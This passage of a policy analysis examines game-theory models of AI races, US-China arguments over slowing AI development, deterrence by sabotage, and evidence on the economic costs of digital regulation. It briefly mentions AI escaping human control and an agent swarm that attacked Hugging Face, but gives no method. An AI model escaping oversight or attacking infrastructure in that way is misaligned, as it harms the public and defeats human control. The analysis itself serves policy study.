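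In general, a team that wants to overtake a leader with safety level s and lead Δ must accept a safety level of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to that team, where e is enmity. The team therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can maintain without giving the other team a reason to overtake is Δ/e, capped at 1. In the example this is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity were only 0.25, the level would rise to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 percent.

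Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply for two teams with enmity 0.5.

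| What the teams know | Capability matters less (μ = 0.5) | Capability matters more (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 78% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 23% |

According to the paper's abstract, more information increases the danger, but the full results are more mixed. Knowing nothing is always safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous can change. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, so a disaster can happen only if every team, including the winner, is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader gambles if the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. At high μ, two strong but closely matched teams are more likely than two weak ones, so making capabilities public adds danger.

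Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. At μ = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises it from 50 to 80 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67 to 83 percent if every team knows every team's capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, because an extra team then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that cut corners on safety.

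### What information about a rival does

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They varied how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

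States compete less if they learn that a rival's capability is far from their own, but they cut safety sharply to win if they learn that it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making everyone's capabilities public is safer than letting states know only their own, except when the race is highly decisive. What Armstrong and colleagues call the "curse of too much information" therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a tiny lead is enough to win. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves.

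Hiding capabilities is also risky because a state that overestimates its rival may focus too much on speed. The builders of the first atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany was developing one too. The United States went ahead partly because of this fear, even though some physicists worried until the first test in 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

Information about capabilities is different from information about compliance. In the repeated game, states need to know only whether a rival has broken its promise, and learning this faster always makes restraint easier. An inspector's report may contain both kinds of information. A count of a rival's chips shows whether it has exceeded a cap, but also how close it is to catching up, and in a decisive race knowing this could tempt both sides to cut safety. This risk, like the fear of espionage, is an argument for devices that report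 only whether a chip has complied.

### If disaster is worse than defeat

The most hostile team possible in Armstrong and colleagues' model considers a rival's success and a disaster equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. In its model, a state gets 1 if it safely wins the race to superintelligence, 1 minus the winner's advantage if its rival safely wins, and −C if there is a catastrophe. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe, which lowers its chance of winning.

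For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt. Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, a mutual pause becomes possible once C reaches about 0.8.

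One state's lead can prevent a mutual pause. Suppose C is 2 and one state's lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance. Two equal states with the same fear of catastrophe could have sustained a mutual pause.

The model assumes that if both states pause, one of them still goes on to build a perfectly safe superintelligence, and the delay has no downside. A real moratorium that postponed medical or economic benefits for years would be less attractive, so the real thresholds are probably higher. The 15 percent risk is also the researchers' judgement, based on expert surveys whose answers vary widely.

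Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. We can learn little from this evidence about what leaders in Beijing believe, and we can't infer from public worry how leaders weigh the danger against military advantage. Two of the seven researchers also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe.

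### Safety research and frustrated laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that improving safety research and sharing it with rivals can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, two states gain knowledge over time and repeatedly decide whether to deploy a new technology or wait. They can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build or a weaker version that they understand better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both.

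In one example with fairly low enmity, both states at first hold off deploying the most powerful version of the technology if it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time they deploy it. They deploy a weaker and safer version only if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 percent, they deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that cuts the danger from 21 to 16 percent makes each deployment safer but raises the overall chance of disaster, because the states now take a risk they used to avoid. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Larger improvements do lower the overall chance of disaster, and so do improvements to technology that states would have deployed anyway, as bitter rivals often would.

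Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, found that faster safety progress favours restraint. They treat safety as a threshold below which AI carries no risk. Faster progress therefore lets companies that pace themselves grow more quickly, so they give up less by not racing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a partial improvement leaves a real risk but makes it worth taking. The effect of sharing safety research may therefore depend on whether the research removes a danger or only reduces it.

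The two kinds of model also differ on whether a big lead is safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead always lets the leader be more careful when capabilities are public. Stafford and colleagues found that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance. The laggard gambles because it has little hope of winning otherwise. If it caught up, it could pursue the same advantage more safely. The leader, in turn, may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The results differ because the team with the highest score wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas deployment can succeed or fail by chance in Stafford and colleagues' model.

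Other countries could increase the risk by helping whichever power is behind. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning tends to give up, but help might make it just strong enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may be better, since doing so never increases the risk in their model.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two falls within a middle range, presumably because a leader that is barely ahead has few discoveries to offer, while one with a large lead doesn't need to worry much about the laggard catching up.

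### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes that the players are identical and that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate regardless of what either spends on it. It acknowledges as a limitation that companies and smaller states may also be in the race. Extra players make trust harder. In the stag hunt above, a state that thinks its only rival is 80 percent likely to hold back will hold back too. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 41 percent, so the state will race if a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement.

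Most of the models also assume that both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, caution could last only if the shared cost was above 2. If one country puts it at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one then does better by accelerating too. Persuading a sceptical rival of the danger may therefore achieve more than promising it restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger in an interactive model, which is reasonable because nobody can measure it.

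The models leave out domestic politics almost entirely, treating a country as one decision-maker that can also direct its companies. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces a four-year election cycle and may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win the next election. In the repeated game, a leader who expects to leave office before cheating comes to light has little reason to fear the punishment. A successor might also abandon the agreement, which would make the other side less willing to rely on it.

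Finally, the size of the prize for coming first is an assumption. Abraham and colleagues accept that a country might do better by coming second and learning from the first mover's efforts. They also suggest that the United States may be concentrating on building frontier models and China on putting AI to wide use, which would mean they are partly pursuing different prizes. If a country loses little by coming second, racing alone is worth less than the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma above, and countries need less trust in each other to hold back.

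## The argument that whoever slows down loses

Many American officials believe that coming first in AI is worth a great deal, though game theory can't establish how much. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also says that "onerous regulation" could hold America back. In September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Chen in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

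Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the argument repeatedly. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, ranking it above safety and job losses (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 20 November, just after the Shenzhen summit, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Senator Jim Banks fears that China would "dominate us" if it won (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026).

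China's State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition in its 2017 development plan and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The full argument has five premises:

1. Being first brings a lasting advantage.
2. The rival is close behind.
3. The rival will not slow down, even if someone offers it a deal.
4. Limits slow a country down materially.
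5. Losing is worse than the added risk of accident or misuse that comes with speed.

Someone who only opposes slowing down alone can do without the claim about deals. Someone who opposes an international agreement needs it.

### What being first would bring

Officials have two kinds of advantage in mind and often treat them as one. The first comes from market share. If most of the world builds on American chips and models, American firms will set the standards and collect the revenue. This advantage depends more on wide use than on having the newest model, and the White House considers slow adoption, especially in large organisations, a bigger bottleneck than the supply of models. A country could gain this advantage with models that are several months old, so a limit on the most powerful ones might do little to weaken its position.

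The other advantage would come from AI that speeds up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. As the head of Anthropic, he is well placed to know but also has an interest in the claim. If he is right, a short lead could grow into a large one. If some measure of ability doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead has twice its rival's ability. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead gives the developer 64 times its rival's ability.

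It is less clear what the leader could do with such an advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" He points out that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars, and that nobody has explained how a slightly better model would outweigh them.

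History gives little support to the idea that an early lead lasts. In the space race, to which the White House compares AI, the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human into orbit and still fell behind within a decade. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but could not stop the Soviets from building their own. AI may be easier to copy than rockets or bombs. Amodei has accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and a competitor that can do this well will not stay far behind. The best reply is that AI, unlike rockets and bombs, helps design its successors.

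### How close China is

Bessent has given several estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI. In April 2026 he put the United States three to six months ahead, according to the Miami Herald. By late May China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In November he said China was "probably many years behind", but he was talking about chips, where the gap may well be larger than for models.

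The research group Epoch AI compares models by combining their scores on many tests. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is better evidence than an official's impression, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep stronger models in-house for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, which would make a trailing model look closer than it is. Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI who appears in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

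The size of the gap determines how long a leader can slow down alone before losing its lead. Suppose the follower keeps advancing at the leader's old pace. If the leader slows by a quarter, for example, its lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month. The table gives the number of months until the follower catches up.

| Leader's initial lead | Slows by a quarter | Slows by half | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
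| 3 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 months | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 14 months | 56 | 28 | 14 |

A leader that slows down slightly stays ahead for longer than one that stops, but the total delay is the same. A leader with a seven-month lead that slows by a quarter takes 28 months to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in 21, a delay of seven months, and by then the follower has caught up. The leader can't postpone dangerous capabilities by more than its lead, whatever pace it chooses, because the follower would then reach them first.

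Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, and he believes coordinated pacing could provide this without giving up the American lead. If that lead matches Epoch's average estimate, American companies could not delay that long on their own without losing it. Either China would have to slow down too, or the gap would have to widen, which may be why he also calls for tighter chip controls in his essay. This calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Chinese developers who rely on distillation or on published American methods would slow down when the Americans did, and the lead would last longer.

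Analysts also disagree about how a lead in AI affects the prospects for agreement. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks with China. Chris McGuire thinks that China's belief that it can catch up complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA. Bessent thinks China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. In May he doubted that there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

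Chan and McGuire could both be right, since Chan describes the leader's beliefs and McGuire the follower's. Washington may consider a seven-month lead comfortable while Beijing considers it temporary. But a state that is willing to talk may still refuse limits. Trump felt secure enough to hold talks in Shenzhen, yet he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports.

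### Would China refuse a deal?

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 drew the clearest Chinese response so far to the idea of slowing down. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

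The essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" of a pursuit of technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The state newspaper China Daily was also hostile, but said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Chinese standards officials have themselves warned that AI may escape human control.

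So China rejected a slowdown that came with measures to hold China back. We can infer little from this about how it would answer an offer of equal limits, because the American government has not made one, and Trump dismissed the essay within days. A sceptic can fairly reply that friendly words in a state newspaper do not commit China to anything. Chen reports that Amodei himself told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

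The column in The New Indian Express uses the race model by Roussel and colleagues to criticise Amodei's answer. The column argues that when a leader is willing to pause and a laggard is not, the laggard stops racing once it fears a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not increase this fear. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about incidents with Beijing. The criticism is strong if the aim is for China to decide to stop. Chip controls might still slow China down against its will, which is probably what Amodei wants from them.

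Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate. In his view, the story of a Chinese race suits American companies that want to avoid regulation, and it could become true by convincing Beijing that China has to race. The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 fits his account. Its headline targets are for the use of AI, with agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

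There are good replies to him. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has said that his goal is AGI. A government that is now putting AI to wide use could quickly move the same engineers to a sprint, and outsiders don't know what China's leaders have decided in private. A Chinese sprint is therefore possible and worth watching for. But Bessent and Banks's argument requires that a sprint be under way, or at least likely enough to rule out an offer, and they have not published evidence of that.

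### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged an arms race before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. The air force, which stood to receive many of the American missiles built in response, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

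In August 1960 an American spy satellite returned its first pictures of Soviet territory. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians usually put the true number at four. The United States already had several dozen, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

Better information corrected the belief but didn't reverse the build-up, and the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets knew how far behind they were, which was one reason they put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962. That deployment brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

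The comparison with AI is imperfect. Trump and Bessent say that America is ahead, so they are not repeating Kennedy's mistake about who leads. They could still be wrong about what China intends or how much a lead is worth, and satellite photographs cannot settle either question. But as in Kennedy's time, the companies that warn most loudly about the rival would also profit from government support against it, and the rival's boasts about its progress make the warnings more believable.

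Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but they had already tested one in August. The missile gap is therefore a reason to check claims about a rival before acting on them, but it doesn't show that such claims are usually false.

### What slowing down costs

Most of the evidence on this comes from companies. At the end of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on pacing the frontier. Amodei adopted the phrase in September, using it to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run SpaceXAI and Google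 DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

These executives' support suggests they don't think every slowdown would ruin them, but the slowdown they backed is a coordinated one, in which no competitor gains. The New Indian Express notes that none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsements did not commit them to a particular pace. Their companies also stand to benefit. A rule that slows everyone helps whoever is in front, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

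Other companies have resisted. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay a few weeks later. He may have changed his mind, or he may have objected only to that regulator.

David Sacks, who signed the White House's plan as its adviser on AI, has said that the leading companies need no permission to slow down, and that legal liability already gives them a reason to avoid harm. Amodei answers that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. (Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce.) In a second essay, quoted at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that regulation is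 needed in addition to liability and proposes a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. In response to worries about China, Amodei argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain its rival.

OpenAI's delay of its training runs that summer is one modest test of how far a real slowdown sets a developer back. Alberto, writing soon after Amodei's essay, still counted OpenAI as one of two American companies that dominated the frontier, so a delay of weeks evidently did not make it lose that position. A national limit lasting years would be a much harder test, and no country has tried one on frontier training.

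The competitive disadvantage must also depend on the limit. Admitting a few evaluators takes staff time and exposes some secrets, while a cap on compute could stop a company from training its next model. Some rules might even speed up adoption. The White House lists complicated regulation among the reasons for slow adoption, but also a lack of clear governance and risk standards, which a government could fix by writing rules.

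Delay also causes harm that has nothing to do with rivals. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Comparing defeat with disaster

Even if Bessent is right that Chinese leadership in AI is the biggest risk, that would not justify speed, because the case for speed depends on how much it changes each risk. Suppose that going faster lowers the chance of losing from 30 to 20 percent and raises the chance of a disaster from 5 to 10 percent. Losing is still more likely than a disaster, but going faster is worthwhile only if losing is more than half as bad as the disaster. Nobody knows the real figures, and officials who rank the two dangers rarely offer estimates.

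Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though this figure is a guess. Bauschard finds a contradiction here. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, armies and alliances irrelevant.

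*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, develops this objection by arguing that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If the winner would gain decisive military power, the country that is behind has a reason to attack before that happens. If the technology is that powerful, a hurried developer is more likely to lose control of it. And if the developer keeps control, a small group inside the winning country would hold enough power to threaten its democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

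One of the two main replies from supporters of speed is that somebody will build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that refusing to build it may place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, and Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules. This is a strong reply to a proposal that America stop alone, but it answers Katzke and Futerman, who want both sides to stop, only if China would refuse or cheat.

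The other reply is that the stakes may be lower. AI might bring a valuable edge in trade and war without making anyone supreme, in which case the loser has less reason to attack and the developer has less to fear from its own system. That is plausible, but it also weakens the case for speed. A country can recover from losing an ordinary edge, so the claim that "nothing else would matter" no longer holds, and the leader can take more care. It is hard to find stakes high enough to make losing fatal that would still leave the winner safe.

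### Sabotage in place of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same fear of a rival's breakthrough but propose a different policy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, covertly at first and by open attack if necessary. Since each side can expect this, each has a reason not to seek dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

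Deterrence is attractive because it requires little trust. It depends only on each side's ability and will to do damage, whereas a treaty depends on both sides keeping a promise. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by being clear about what would provoke them.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted the nuclear comparison in their response, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas with AI a state would have to strike first, to prevent something that had not yet happened. Such a strike could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

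The attacker would also have to time its strike, which means knowing that a rival's unreleased model was near a dangerous threshold, and nobody agrees on where that threshold lies. If it struck too late, copies of the weights might survive the destruction of a data centre. Defenders of the idea can answer that deterrence has often worked without precise red lines, because uncertainty makes both sides careful. But uncertainty can also make them nervous, and a state that expected sabotage could easily mistake an accidental break-in by AI agents for a deliberate attack.

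Like a treaty, the proposal also depends on each side being able to see what the other is building, because otherwise it won't know when to threaten. But a government that fears attack has good reason to bury or scatter its data centres, which would make it harder to carry out the threat or enforce any later agreement.

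## The argument that limits on AI cost growth

Many objections to limits on AI concern prosperity rather than military power. In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that the European Union (EU) was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held back technological progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). He urged the EU to follow the American free-market approach.

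This argument counts against a limit only if AI raises productivity substantially, the limit slows AI's development or use, and the growth lost is worth more than the harm prevented. Companies and investors may also move to countries with looser rules, which would increase the loss. Economists have studied the costs of digital rules in some detail but have rarely weighed them against the harm those rules prevent.

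### How much growth is at stake

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ about tenfold. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy made up of tasks for which firms would profitably use AI (about 4.6 percent) by the amount he expected AI to cut the cost of those tasks (about 14 percent). In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that AI could eventually raise world output by 7 percent, partly because they thought it could take over as much as a quarter of current work.

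Studies of single workplaces find larger effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who didn't. Those with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Support work suits AI unusually well, so most jobs may gain less. Acemoglu's forecast may be too low because he relied on experiments with models that are now years old, though better models raise output only when firms change how they work.

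These forecasts allow a rough calculation of what a delay would cost. If a limit postponed every benefit of AI by one year, the loss would equal one year of the eventual gain. For an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States, that is $200 billion on Acemoglu's estimate and $2.1 trillion if the eventual gain is 7 percent. The loss would be larger if AI made economies grow faster permanently. But a limit on frontier models alone would postpone only part of the gain, because firms could continue to adopt existing models.

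### What happened after the GDPR

Most of the evidence on digital rules comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The law restricts how companies use personal data, often requires them to ask for consent, and gives people the right to see, correct or erase the data a company holds on them. Fines can reach 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

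Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages launches also prevents some successes. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the value users get from apps, beyond what they pay, by 32 percent.

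These numbers hold only if the GDPR caused the fall. The law covers any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so there was no obvious comparison group of unaffected apps. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the study therefore probably overestimated how many apps the law drove out, and that other factors may better explain the changes in the Play Store. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey is more direct evidence that the law had some effect, but it missed developers who had gone out of business and can't confirm that a third of all apps disappeared because of the law.

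Using American technology companies as a control group, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European ones fell in relative terms after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Critics often put the relative drop at 26 percent. But the study covers only the short run, and the comparison can exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves $10 million from a European startup to an American one, Europe loses $10 million, but the gap between the two widens by $20 million.

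Another much-quoted claim is that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for European firms. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness helped persuade the EU to loosen its AI rules, has made this claim. Mert Demirer and colleagues studied seven years of records from a cloud-computing company and found that European firms stored 26 percent less data, and processed 15 percent less, than they would have if they had followed the trend of comparable American firms. They calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data.

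*Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, objects that the GDPR makes data more expensive by design, because it requires firms to collect no more than they need. At least part of the 20 percent therefore comes from protecting privacy. The rest may come from clumsy rules, which the EU could fix without reducing privacy, but the estimate doesn't separate the two.

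Small firms carry a disproportionate share of the burden. Complying with the GDPR costs a small or medium-sized company up to €500,000 a year and a large one up to €10 million, according to figures from Draghi's report that Bruegel cites. Much of this cost is fixed, so a large company can spread it over more customers. Markets for web technology became more concentrated after the law took effect. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, adds that web traffic and data use in Europe fell by 10 to 15 percent. Some of that measured drop may not be real, since websites can lose track of visitors who refuse consent.

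### The quarrel over the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must test them, document how they work and make sure people can oversee them. Nobody has measured what these duties cost in practice, because the EU postponed them before they took effect.

The available figures are therefore forecasts. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, predicted that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth.

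Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's figures, replied that this prediction applied a worst-case cost of 17 percent much too widely. Only high-risk systems whose makers lacked suitable procedures would incur it. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk. If these accounted for a tenth of spending on AI, a 17 percent cost would add 1.7 percent to the total. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how many systems the law would cover.

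Compliance also has costs beyond paperwork. Bruegel cites a study of online shops in which removing gender bias from prediction models raised financial costs by 8 to 10 percent, because the shops lost information that helped them sell. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against such bias, so they may face similar losses.

The European Commission's low cost estimates deserve as much suspicion as its critics' high ones. Bruegel examined the impact assessments for 14 important digital proposals the Commission had made since 2019 and found that none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth.

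### Why Europe fell behind

European companies make up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American companies make up 73 percent. Many critics blame European regulation for this gap, but Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes it mainly to four other differences between the two economies.

The European market is fragmented. Amazon could begin by selling English-language books to the whole United States, whereas a European bookseller would have faced many languages and national laws. European startups can usually find early funding but often depend on American investors later, partly because European pension funds have less freedom to invest in risky companies. Harsh bankruptcy laws also discourage Europeans from starting such companies. The United States attracts more foreign talent, and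 Bradford cites a study that found that 55 percent of America's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder. In a later summary of her case, she added Europe's inflexible labour markets to these reasons.

The timing of European regulation also seems to support her. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*, an opinion article that draws on her work, argues that Europe had almost no meaningful technology regulation before 2010. If light rules were enough to produce tech giants, Europe should have produced its own while Google and Amazon were growing.

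The best reply is that Europe did have relevant rules in those years. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995, and its laws gave websites less protection from liability for users' posts than a 1996 US law, which largely removed that liability. The legal scholar Anupam Chander, whose work Bradford discusses, argues that this difference helped American internet companies grow. Tal Zarsky, another scholar, thinks that if the whole world had been subject to the directive, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon".

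Some of the causes Bradford gives are themselves regulations, such as bankruptcy law and employment law. ECIPE (2025), a think tank that favours free trade, wants the EU to harmonise tax, labour and company law because differences between member states hold back trade and investment. Bradford can accept this point because she defends digital regulation rather than regulation in general, but her thesis is closer than it first appears to the complaint that Europe has too many rules.

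A law can be a minor reason for Europe's lag and still cost more than it is worth. The causes of the lag may also make each other worse, because a startup that struggles to raise money will find a fixed compliance cost harder to pay. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, which found that overlapping and complex rules placed a disproportionate burden on small companies and startups working on advanced technology.

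Bradford is probably right that repealing digital laws would not give Europe its own Google, and Bruegel also doubts that regulation is the most important cause of the gap. But she compares two economies that differ in many ways, so her comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

### Would companies leave?

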